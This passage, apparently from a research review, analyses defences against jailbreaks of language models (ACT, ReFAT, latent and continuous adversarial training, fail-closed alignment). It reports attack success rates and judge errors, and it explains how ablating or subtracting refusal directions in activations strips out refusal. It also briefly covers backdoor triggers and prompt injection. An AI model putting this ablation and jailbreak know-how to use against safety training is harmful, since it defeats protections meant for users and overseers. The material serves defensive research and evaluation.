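If the plain request has an activation of (5, 5) and the jailbreak has (2, 3), the penalty is 3² + 2² = 13. The penalty is zero only when the two activations match in every dimension. The method depends on the original model refusing the plain request, since otherwise the copy learns to imitate a compliant answer.

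The researchers compared ACT with output-level training on the same pairs. In output-level training, the copy learns to write out the original model's response to the plain request, including its reasoning. Each training set had about 100 harmful pairs and 100 harmless prompts.

| Model | Trained attacker's success (%): undefended / output-level / ACT | MMLU (%): undefended / output-level / ACT |
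|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 30 / 0 | 80.3 / 79.3 / 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 / 36 / 14 | 60.9 / 58.8 / 57.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 / 15 / 0 | 75.9 / 73.5 / 70.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 / 1 / 1 | 83.1 / 80.7 / 75.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 / 57 / 33 | 69.6 / 69.2 / 66.9 |

The attacker was a model with 7 billion parameters that wrote jailbreak prompts. The researchers trained a new one by reinforcement learning against each defended model, using 15 harmful behaviours and about 1,800 attempts. It then had 40 tries at each request and could see the target's earlier replies and their scores. One success in 40 was enough to count the request as broken, so 0% on Qwen3-8B is an impressive result. (The 95% confidence interval extends to 4%.)

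Still, this attacker was some way from the strongest possible. On Qwen3-1.7B with output-level training, it succeeded on 36% of requests with 40 tries, while fixed jailbreak prompts succeeded on 51% with a single prompt each. The examples it started from were also in the style of PAIR, the method that produced the jailbreaks in the defence's training data, so the test may have stayed close to that data. The researchers acknowledge that attacks with direct access to gradients might get through.

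The same method was less robust against prompt injection. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded 0.7% of the time against the ACT version of Qwen3-8B, but a trained attacker succeeded on 59.3% of examples within eight tries. Testing with only fixed attacks would have missed nearly all of this weakness.

An attacker with access to the activations could also undo the jailbreak defence on some models. The researchers averaged the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens, which gave one direction per layer. When they subtracted a large multiple of each direction, the ACT version of Qwen3-8B refused only 1.2% of jailbreaks instead of about 95%. The subtraction also undid the defence on Qwen3-1.7B, but not on Gemma.

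Another test replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output-level training complied. The state at a handful of tokens before the reasoning starts seems to determine much of what the model does, even though the model can still attend to the full text of the jailbreak while it answers.

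ACT is therefore good evidence that training on activations can produce some real robustness to text attacks, though the evidence is weaker for attackers with larger budgets. The training also lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points.

### Errors by the judge

Errors in judging the answers can also make a low attack success rate misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge marked as successful had failed, so their published success rates may be too high.

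This can happen even with a fairly accurate judge, because its false positives make up a larger share of the measured success rate as a defence improves. Suppose the judge flags 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 4% of failures. On an undefended model where half the attacks succeed, the measured rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.04 × 50% = 47%, and nearly all the flagged answers are harmful. If a defence cuts true success to 2%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.04 × 98% ≈ 5.7%, and more than two thirds of the flagged answers are false positives.

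After ReFAT, GCG succeeded slightly more often than ablation on Llama-3-8B, by 13.3% to 10.4%. That gap counted against the strong version of the targeted account. But the trained model's attack success rate was 7.6% even with no attack, and some of the GCG prompts that still worked produced answers in Italian or slang, on which a judge may make different mistakes. A three-point difference between attacks on a well-defended model is hard to interpret without reading the answers.

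*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 100 HarmBench behaviours, five kinds of attack and four models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The set was unusually hard because it contained only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as successful attacks, which left out the many easy refusals. The paper reports that 1,437 of 6,642 flagged answers were harmful and gives this as 78%, but it is 22%. If the counts are right, most of the flagged successes were false, as Sheshadri and colleagues suspected of theirs.

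False positives make a defence look worse than it is, but false negatives are more dangerous here because they can make an ineffective defence look robust. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that three general-purpose chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of true successes in the same set of responses. A judge that catches 6% would find only 3 of 50 harmful answers.

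A defence can affect this error by changing how a model writes. Rerouted models often begin a harmful answer and then lapse into meaningless text, so a judge has to decide whether the opening was harmful enough to count. If the judge is too quick to count garbled answers as failed attacks, the change in style makes the defence look more effective than it is.

The obvious remedy is to check a sample of both successes and failures by hand. In a small check of this kind, Schwinn and Geisler found one mistake among 20 answers the judge had labelled harmful and three among 20 it had labelled harmless. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so false positives are unlikely to explain their result for circuit breakers.

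### One number with two possible causes

Even if a defence passes all these tests, its success may be only weak evidence of whether jailbreaks push directly against refusal or lower it through many small overlaps.

The projection onto the refusal direction is a single number that adds up the contributions of all the features an attack changes. In the earlier example, harmful requests had an average projection of 7. A direct attack could lower it to 3 through one feature that points along the refusal direction, and an interference attack could do the same through 512 unrelated features that each overlap slightly with that direction. We therefore can't tell from the projection alone which attack was used.

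ReFAT's ablation sets this projection to zero during training, whatever it was before. A model that learns to refuse at zero no longer needs a high projection to refuse, so it should be better protected against both attacks. The targeted and interference accounts may be compatible here, because a jailbreak could cause suppression through interference.

The interference account differs in that the 512 features also move the activation by about 11 at right angles to the refusal direction, and ReFAT never trains the model to withstand that movement. If later layers also use other directions to detect harm, this movement might disrupt them. The interference account therefore gives somewhat less reason to expect broad protection from ReFAT, but doesn't rule it out.

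The other defences have the same problem. ACT pulls the whole activation back to where the plain request would have put it, so it can reverse one large push or hundreds of small ones. The direction the researchers extracted from it doesn't help much in telling these cases apart, because averaging over many jailbreaks cancels whatever varies from prompt to prompt. If each jailbreak used a different set of overlaps, the average would still show mainly their shared effect on refusal.

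Latent adversarial training allows perturbations in any direction, which again includes both possibilities. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) tested this kind of training against its own attack on internal states and makes the same point that a lower success rate doesn't identify a particular geometry of the model's safety features. Circuit breakers act on the internal state that produces the harmful answer, so their success is weak evidence of how the attack got past refusal.

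### How far a result should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change our view. For the targeted account $T$, the interference account $I$ and a result $E$,

$$\frac{P(T\mid E)}{P(I\mid E)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(I)}\times\frac{P(E\mid T)}{P(E\mid I)} .$$

Let $E$ be the result that ablating the refusal direction in training protects a model against many kinds of attack. Suppose $E$ has probability 0.8 under the targeted account and 0.6 under the interference account. Nobody has derived these numbers from either account. They only illustrate the argument that both accounts predict some protection and that the targeted account makes it slightly more likely.

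| Result | Probability if targeted | Probability if interference | Change in the odds | Targeted account, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad protection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 times, towards targeted | 57% |
| No broad protection | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 times, towards interference | 33% |

Success raises the probability of the targeted account from 50% to only 57%. Adding the third possibility, a generalisation gap, makes the increase smaller still. If training with perturbations mainly teaches a model to recognise harm more widely, broad protection might have a probability of 0.7. If each account started at one third, the targeted account would rise to 38%, interference would fall to 29%, and the generalisation gap would stay at 33%.

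Three independent results of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.33³ ≈ 2.4, but results that overlap raise the odds by less. Yu and colleagues took ReFAT's training data from Zou and colleagues, and both groups tested Llama-3-8B and used HarmBench. If something about that model or those data made the model easy to defend, that would improve both results.

Weak tests also reduce the shift. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attacks were too weak to break any defence, in which case the model would look robust under either account. The probabilities of apparent success become 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The odds change by a factor of only 1.125, and the targeted account ends with a probability of 53%.

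In the table, failure is more informative than success because both accounts predicted that the defence would probably work. The difference grows when an account makes a bolder prediction. If the targeted account gave success a probability of 0.95, success would multiply its odds by about 1.6, but failure would divide them by 8. The claims that every attack works by ablating the refusal direction and that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack are both this bold, so one well-checked exception is stronger evidence against either claim than another success is for it.

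But a defence can also fail for reasons unrelated to either account, such as a bad learning rate. Suppose this happens in 30% of attempts to train one. The probabilities of failure then become 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44 and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the factor by which a failure changes the odds falls from 2 to about 1.3. A failure is therefore most useful as evidence when the defence has demonstrably achieved its immediate aim. ReFAT largely did so on Llama-3-8B, where it cut the success rate of ablation itself from 53.3% to 10.4%. If a text attack often succeeds against that model, poor training against ablation is unlikely to be the reason.

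For a defence's failure to count against an account of how jailbreaks work, the account must also predict that the defence would hold. Every account predicts that an unlimited embedding attack will succeed, so Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate does almost nothing to help us choose between them. Text attacks are more relevant. For example, the failures of circuit breakers in long conversations tested the claim that harmful answers share one state. Nasr and colleagues' 100% success rate with text attacks also counts against a universal defence. But we can't tell from the rate alone whether their prompts led the model to harmful answers through states that training had missed, or disguised the harm so well that the rerouting never started.

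### Controls that would separate the explanations

Results are more informative when a control rules out an alternative explanation. The most basic control is ordinary refusal training on the same examples. Without it, any benefit of an intervention on activations may come from the extra refusals in the data. Yu and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both ran this control and got quite different results on Llama-3-8B.

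A second control should perturb the model during training in a direction unrelated to refusal. If that protects the model equally well, the benefit comes from training under perturbation in general. Yu and colleagues used random directions when they analysed attacks, but they didn't compare their trained models with one trained with a random direction ablated.

That control would need some care, because removing a random direction hardly disturbs the model. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a refusal component of 3. In 4,096 dimensions, its component along a random direction is typically only 10/64 ≈ 0.16. A fairer test would move the activation by 3 along the random direction. An even better test would move it along a direction that the model uses for something else, such as the language of the prompt, because a change along a random direction may have little effect on later layers.

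Zou and colleagues tried something similar for rerouting. They pulled harmful activations towards random vectors instead of pushing them to a right angle with their old position. Training failed with one fixed random vector and with new vectors centred on zero, but it worked with a new vector of positive numbers at every step. The destination therefore doesn't seem to matter much, as long as training can reliably move the activations away from where they were. This supports the idea that disrupting the harmful state is what protects the model, though it doesn't show how a prompt reaches that state.

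The two versions of a defence should also learn from the same data, for about the same time, and end up equally capable. ACT and output-level training used identical pairs, but ACT trained for up to 70 epochs and most of the output-level models for four to six. ACT also lost more on MMLU with every model. Some of its advantage on Qwen3-8B, a 0% attack success rate against 30%, may come from changing the model more and not from where the training signal was applied. Plotting attack success against lost capability for several strengths of each method would show whether supervising the activations has an advantage of its own.

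## Whether protecting one direction works as well as protecting all of them

ReFAT protects a model against the loss of one direction, while latent adversarial training (LAT) protects it against perturbations in any direction. If jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal along that one direction, LAT's compute-heavy search for the worst perturbation should add little protection. If they also work through other directions, LAT should stop prompts that get past ReFAT.

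### Searching for the worst perturbation

Sheshadri and colleagues train Llama-3-8B on harmful requests $x$, each paired with a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$.

1. Add a perturbation $\delta$ to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but only at the tokens of the request.
2. Adjust $\delta$ by gradient descent to make the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. Whenever the perturbation at a layer grows longer than a limit $\epsilon$, shrink it back to that length.
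3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the model's weights towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer.
4. On harmless conversations, with no perturbation, penalise any change in the model's predictions.

The inner search and the outer training use the same loss with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\delta)=-\log P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)\big),\qquad \|\delta_l\|_2\le\epsilon,$$

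$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}(\theta)=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(\tilde y\mid x,\delta)\big).$$

The penalty in step 4 is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's.

For a request of 20 tokens, LAT's search adjusts 20 × 4,096 × 4 = 327,680 numbers. ReFAT's ablation needs no search once the refusal direction is known, which explains most of the difference in computation. Yu and colleagues count 11 forward and 11 backward passes in LAT for each one in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.5 forward and 1 backward in ReFAT.

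LAT covers every direction, including the refusal direction, but only up to the size limit. In the earlier example, harmful requests average (5, 5) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the limit is 2 and a gradient step produces the perturbation (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. LAT shrinks it to (−1.2, −1.6) to meet the limit, which moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4) and lowers its projection onto the refusal direction from 7 to 5. Ablation, which resets that component to its harmless average, would lower the projection to 2, so this training never exposes the model to a change that large.

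A round limit is also a slightly odd way to treat all directions alike, because activations naturally vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues tried scaling the limit to match this variation, though only when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot less thoroughly and lost less general ability.

### Untargeted LAT and perturbed embeddings

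The version above is targeted, because the search aims at a particular harmful answer. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier, untargeted version, in which the search only pushes the model away from the desired answer. This version was meant to protect against failures that developers can neither describe nor trigger.

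Targeted LAT keeps part of this advantage, since developers need an example of the bad behaviour but not of the input that causes it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models with backdoors, secret phrases that make a model answer harmfully. Without using the phrase, they trained the models to prefer harmless answers. They then scored the models' answers to prompts that contained it, with higher scores for safer answers. For one phrase, ordinary preference training raised the score from −10.1 to −4.3, and the same training with LAT raised it to 2.5. A defence like ReFAT would first have to find the direction the backdoor uses.

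Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs a similar search on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this kind of training with perturbations at the four hidden layers to train the model they present as their jailbreak defence, so "LAT" in the Llama-3-8B results refers to the combination.

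### How much refusal training achieves alone

Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with refusal training on the same data. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs for each defence. AutoPrompt is an older token search from the same family as GCG, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with a long series of example exchanges.

| | Original | Refusal training | Untargeted LAT | Targeted LAT |
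|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answers | 48.8 | 13.5 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone accounts for 84% of the total reduction in attack success, for both GCG and prefilled answers. The perturbations still removed about three quarters of the remaining successes with GCG and about half of those with prefilling.

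PAIR differs in that refusal training made the model slightly more vulnerable to it, and only the perturbations helped. When Sheshadri and colleagues scored the answers again with HarmBench's judge, PAIR's success rate was 54.0% on the original model, 60.3% after refusal training and 9.3% after LAT. These figures are much higher than the first scores, but the three models rank in the same order.

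Untargeted LAT did worse than refusal training against prefilled answers and GCG, although it also searched in every direction. One likely reason is that an optimiser can make a refusal unlikely by pushing the model into states where it writes nonsense. Learning to refuse from those states may not help much when a prompt makes the model start to comply. How well a search over all directions works therefore depends on its objective, and an advantage of ablating the refusal direction is that it makes the model comply.

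The Llama-2-7B results, unlike those for Llama-3, separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. With HarmBench's judge, GCG succeeded 49.0% of the time after refusal training, 8.0% after adding perturbed embeddings and 1.8% after also perturbing the hidden layers. PAIR's rate fell from 31.7% to 17.7% and then to 5.0%. Perturbing the hidden layers therefore reduced the success of both attacks beyond what perturbing the embeddings achieved. The 49.0% figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 24 points, so results must have varied widely across the three training runs.

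In Yu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, refusal training gave Llama-3-8B almost no protection against GCG. Their version trained the model only to imitate refusals, while Sheshadri and colleagues' version also trained it to make harmful answers less likely. This added loss term, often called the away loss, may explain much of the difference in results, though the training data also differed.

### One direction against many

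Yu and colleagues make the most direct comparison between protecting one direction and protecting all of them. They tested ReFAT, CAT, LAT and R2D2 in the same evaluation, using 400 harmful requests and averaging the results from three judges. Each cell gives the success rates of the GCG, PAIR and ablation attacks, in that order.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
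| None | 27.1 / 29.9 / 53.3 | 63.5 / 69.7 / 85.6 | 61.4 / 38.4 / 92.8 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 / 29.1 / 50.8 | 57.5 / 43.4 / 70.0 | 54.7 / 29.5 / 44.2 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 / 19.4 / 43.9 | 22.7 / 39.5 / 44.6 | Training was unstable |
| CAT | 11.8 / 16.1 / 36.5 | 19.9 / 45.7 / 67.2 | 14.9 / 14.8 / 64.4 |
| LAT | 9.1 / 20.7 / 45.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| ReFAT | 13.3 / 11.5 / 10.4 | 16.6 / 21.8 / 21.1 | 11.6 / 8.8 / 18.8 |

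ReFAT and LAT protect Llama-3-8B about equally well against prompt-based attacks. LAT did better against GCG by 4 percentage points, roughly twice the standard error expected from 400 requests, and ReFAT did better against PAIR by 9. Averaged over GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the human-written templates, the attack success rate was 7.8% for ReFAT, 9.0% for LAT and 9.2% for CAT, compared with 16.6% for the original model. On Mistral and Gemma, ReFAT did better than CAT against both GCG and PAIR.

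Protecting a single direction stopped about as many jailbreaks as searching through all of them, which supports the targeted account. It also took roughly a tenth of the computation.

The ablation results are harder to explain. LAT lowered ablation's success rate only from 53.3% to 45.0%, although the refusal direction is among those it covers. One possible reason is that ablation moves activations further than the training perturbations did, because those were limited in size. Another is that Yu and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer, while LAT perturbed only four.

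On Gemma-7B, CAT did far better than refusal training against GCG (14.9% versus 54.7%) but clearly worse against ablation (64.4% versus 44.2%). The ablation gap is almost six times the standard error expected from 400 requests, so the choice of requests is unlikely to have produced it. CAT still made Gemma more resistant to ablation than it was with no defence.

The reversal shows that a model doesn't have a single level of resistance that applies to every attack. If it did, a model that resisted GCG better would also resist ablation better, but on Gemma the ranking of CAT and refusal training reverses between the two attacks. Researchers therefore can't use ablation as a substitute for testing prompts, or the reverse.

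The same pattern appears in Mistral, but it is weaker. CAT lowered GCG's success rate by 38 points more than refusal training did, but lowered ablation's by only 3 points more. Most of the protection CAT added here is therefore against something that ablation doesn't test.

### How the targeted account can answer

A supporter of the targeted account can reply that prompts and ablation act on the same direction to different degrees. A suffix might only partly reduce the refusal component, while ablation removes it completely. A large component can therefore protect a model against suffixes, but the model can resist ablation only if something else also triggers refusal.

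The earlier toy model refuses when two signals add up to more than 4. In this example, only the first signal lies along the refusal direction. The signals are 3 and 5 in a refusal-trained model, and 10 and 2 in a CAT-trained model. A suffix that lowers the first signal by 5 leaves totals of 3 and 7, so only the CAT-trained model still refuses. Ablation instead sets the first signal to 0, which leaves totals of 5 and 2, so only the refusal-trained model still refuses. The two attacks break different models even though both act on the same signal.

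A LessWrong post, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, offers some support for this reply. It reports that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions and that ablation worked better with a direction taken from the LAT model. This support is limited because the reversal concerns CAT, not LAT.

The reply is consistent with the idea that prompts suppress the refusal direction, but it undermines part of the case for ReFAT, which assumes that ablation is close to the worst an attack can do. If prompts only weaken the direction, training a model to refuse even when the direction is completely removed isn't the only way to stop those prompts, and may not be the best.

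One could test the reply by running GCG against the CAT-trained Gemma and measuring the refusal component when the attack fails. If the reply is right, the component should stay high. If it falls to its level on harmless prompts and the model still refuses, CAT must protect the model through something other than this component.

The interference account can explain the reversal too. CAT trains a model against changes spread over many directions, which is how suffixes work under that account, while ablation makes one large change that such training may not cover. LAT's results on Llama-3-8B also fit, because LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG, where interference is most plausible, and worse against PAIR, where it is least plausible. But ReFAT did slightly better than CAT against GCG on both other models, so the pattern isn't reliable.

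### Other differences between the defences

The table compares trained models that differ in more than the perturbation. Yu and colleagues couldn't train LAT themselves, so they tested the LAT-trained Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. Its training requests came from a model prompted with examples from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and half of the 400 test requests also came from AdvBench. The other defences were trained on data that Zou and colleagues had collected. LAT may therefore look better in the table than it would if all the defences had been trained on the same data.

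The tuning may also have favoured ReFAT. Yu and colleagues tried four ablation probabilities and four sets of layers for ReFAT, judging them on small test sets, but used the published settings for CAT and R2D2. They say that small changes to those settings often made CAT and R2D2 much worse, so more tuning might not have helped.

The away loss makes the Gemma reversal especially hard to interpret. CAT included it, but refusal training and ReFAT did not, so the gap between CAT and refusal training could come partly from training the model away from harmful answers rather than from perturbing the embeddings. Adding the away loss to refusal training on Gemma would show how much of the gap it explains. Yu and colleagues also don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, and the Llama-2 results suggest that this variation can be large.

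Finally, all three models are small. The attacks on prompts used HarmBench's default settings, except that PAIR used an open model instead of GPT-4 as its attacker, and none was adapted to a particular defence. A stronger attacker could change the ranking, especially where the defences differ by only a few points.

### Later comparisons

*MixAT* (2025) compared CAT and LAT under another common protocol. A request counts as broken if at least one attack succeeds, which is stricter than averaging over attacks. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. The last column shows the share of harmless but risky-sounding XSTest requests that each model answered.

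| Model | GCG | PAIR | Human templates | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| CAT | 7.5 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| LAT, released model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained | 17.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |

Every attack success rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 test requests, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the two LAT models is large, which suggests the outcome depends a good deal on who trains the model and with what settings.

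The comparison's results also differ from Yu and colleagues' in important ways. They found that CAT roughly halved PAIR's success on Llama-3-8B, whereas it made no difference in this comparison. They also report that the released LAT model complied with 98.0% of harmless XSTest requests, against 63.6% here for what is apparently the same model. If the lower figure is right, some of LAT's protection comes from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones.

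How robust a defence appears also depends on how successful attacks are counted. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) averages success over five tries with each prompt. On a CAT-trained Vicuna-7B, the paper's six attacks had average success rates between 0.4% and 14.4%. A model that usually resists each attack on a request can still fail against one of them, so CAT can look strong by this average but weak by the stricter count in *MixAT*.

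*MixAT* didn't include ReFAT or test ablation, so it can't confirm the reversal on Gemma. But it does suggest another reason why covering every direction may not be enough. CAT trains on all small changes around the plain request, a set that one can write as a ball $\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)$. A thorough rewrite of the request may lie far outside that ball, however many directions the ball covers. The method that *MixAT* proposes therefore adds the same small changes to persuasive rewrites of the request, $\mathcal{R}(x)$:

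$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\big\{x'+\delta\ :\ x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\big\}.$$

On Zephyr-7B, training on persuasive rewrites alone lowered the success rate of PAP, the attack that uses such rewrites, from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG still succeeded 55.0% of the time. CAT was weaker against PAP, which succeeded 25.0% of the time, than against GCG, which succeeded 12.5% of the time. At least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests after training on rewrites and on 67.5% after CAT. Training on both kinds of example separately lowered this to 22.5%, and training on the combined set above lowered it to 15.0%.

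The last two figures differ by only three requests out of 40, so adding the small changes to the rewrites may not matter much. The large improvement came from including both kinds of example, as we would expect if each defence had left a generalisation gap.

Perturbing hidden layers might close that gap without any rewrites. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that models represent concepts more abstractly in their hidden layers, so a small change there could match the effect of completely rewording the input. Their Llama-2 results support this, since perturbing the hidden layers as well cut PAIR's success by more than two thirds. Comparisons between LAT and CAT are mixed. In *MixAT*, PAIR succeeded less often against LAT than against CAT on Llama-3-8B, but on Zephyr-7B it succeeded 85.0% of the time against LAT with the KL penalty and 55.0% against CAT. Yu and colleagues also found LAT slightly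 worse than CAT against PAIR.

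## How robust training changes the way a model encodes refusal

ReFAT, CAT and LAT all make models refuse more reliably, but a lower attack success rate doesn't show what changed inside the model. Training could spread refusal over more directions, duplicate it so that some directions act as backups for others, or concentrate it in fewer directions.

Spreading the refusal signal protects a model differently from duplicating it. In the earlier toy example, refusal depends on the sum of two signals, so removing either one stops refusal. If either signal can trigger refusal when it is high enough on its own, an attacker has to remove both. A concentrated signal is the easiest to ablate, but if it is also large, a prompt may not be able to lower it far enough.

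If jailbreaks suppress a few refusal directions, as the targeted account holds, a hardened model should have either backup directions or an unusually strong refusal signal. Under the interference account, the number of refusal directions matters less than how much they overlap with other features. Robust training should reduce this overlap, perhaps by leaving one clean direction. Backup directions would also help, because a suffix would have to work through features that overlap with all of them in the right way. If jailbreaks exploit a generalisation gap, the model only needs to recognise more kinds of harmful request, and its encoding of refusal may hardly change. Refusal concentrated in one direction is therefore compatible with all three accounts. Backup directions are more informative, but only if they also stop jailbreak prompts.

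The number of refusal directions also depends on how one counts them. The 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* act like a single direction when used for steering, but ablation showed that several components remained. The paper attributes this to a core of features common to all refusals, plus others that shape the style of each kind. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found that five dimensions were not enough to capture refusal in general contexts in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. But according to a summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), the same paper found that one dimension was enough to steer refusals triggered by safety concerns.

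### Refusal after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on its input embeddings, and one with latent adversarial training (LAT). Their LAT was untargeted and applied perturbations only at layer 4, so it differed considerably from the targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues used as a jailbreak defence.

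They paired 100 harmful instructions with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations within each pair, at the last token in layer 14. They then applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the 100 difference vectors. SVD finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the vectors' total squared length, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the largest share of the remainder, and so on.

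Suppose there are only two difference vectors, (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 17 + 17 = 34. The first direction, (1, 0), captures 16 + 16 = 32 of this, or 94%, and the second, (0, 1), captures the other 6%. If the first share is this large, the harmful and harmless instructions differ in nearly the same way in every pair.

The table gives these shares for the three models, followed by the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation.

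| | Original | Embedding-trained | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component, share of variance | 49.4 | 43.8 | 54 |
| Second component | 4.8 | 4.8 | 20 |
| First two together | 54.2 | 48.6 | 74 |
| Refused after ablating the model's own direction | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| Refused after ablating the original model's direction | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| Refused after ablating the LAT model's direction | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

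Abbas and colleagues expected LAT's noise to disperse refusal, but concluded that the noise had concentrated it. This fairly describes the first two components together, but most of the increase is in the second, so one could equally say that LAT turned one main direction into two. The second component may not concern refusal, because the harmful instructions came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the two sets also differ in topic and phrasing.

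They also concluded that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to ablation of its own refusal direction, but the difference from the original model is only 3.5 points and the confidence intervals overlap. When the same direction was ablated in all three models, the LAT model refused the most. There is clearer evidence that ablating the LAT model's direction was a more effective attack on every model.

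The embedding-trained model seemed robust to ablation of its own refusal direction, but its refusal rate was only 13.7% after ablation of the LAT model's direction. Averaging apparently gave a poor estimate of the direction that the embedding-trained model relied on. A test that ablates each model's own estimated direction therefore measures both how much the model depends on one direction and how easily an attacker can find it.

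### Training a model to have backups

Coalson and Hong set out to duplicate refusal deliberately. Their method, fail-closed alignment, extends ReFAT's idea from one direction to as many as ten.

1. Use gradient search to find a direction whose ablation stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to the directions found in earlier rounds.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts while all these directions are missing from its activations, at every layer and token. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.
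4. Start again with the newly trained model. After ten rounds, keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on 50 held-out harmful prompts.

The training data contained 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones. For most models, the original version wrote all the answers, including the refusals.

The directions from different rounds can overlap, so removing them one after another wouldn't work. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 3). Removing the first leaves (0, 3), and then removing the second leaves (−1.44, 1.08), which has a component along the first again. The method avoids this by removing the whole space that the directions span:

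$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-Q_kQ_k^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h},$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are $k$ unit vectors at right angles to one another that span the same space as the $k$ directions.

To test whether this produces backups, Coalson and Hong also trained a comparison Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction removed in each round. In both models, five of the ten directions could cause refusal, each lowering compliance with harmless requests below 80% when added on its own. But as the researchers ablated more of the directions together, the comparison model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 97%, while the fail-closed model's rose only to 1%. The comparison model had therefore spread refusal over several directions without creating backups, whereas the fail-closed model could still refuse without any of the ten.

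The 1% figure overstates the model's robustness, because training had prepared the model for much the same removal. A new gradient search on the trained model found another direction, and ablating it succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% on the original model. The last five of the ten directions were nearly inactive on all the prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that in later rounds the model may encode refusal in nonlinear ways that no direction describes.

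A test on individual neurons gives some independent support. Switching off neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for other tasks raised the attack success rate to at least 85% in three of four original models, with less than an 8% loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks. The fail-closed models had lost about 19% of their accuracy on those tasks before any of them passed 85%.

### Ablation across several defences

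Coalson and Hong also ablated refusal directions in models with other defences. Each cell below gives two attack success rates, the first using a direction found by averaging activations and the second using one found by gradient search. LAT here refers to the targeted version.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 / 63.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
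| CAT | 0.0 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 13.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| LAT | 7.0 / 3.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| DeepRefusal | 1.0 / 2.5 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
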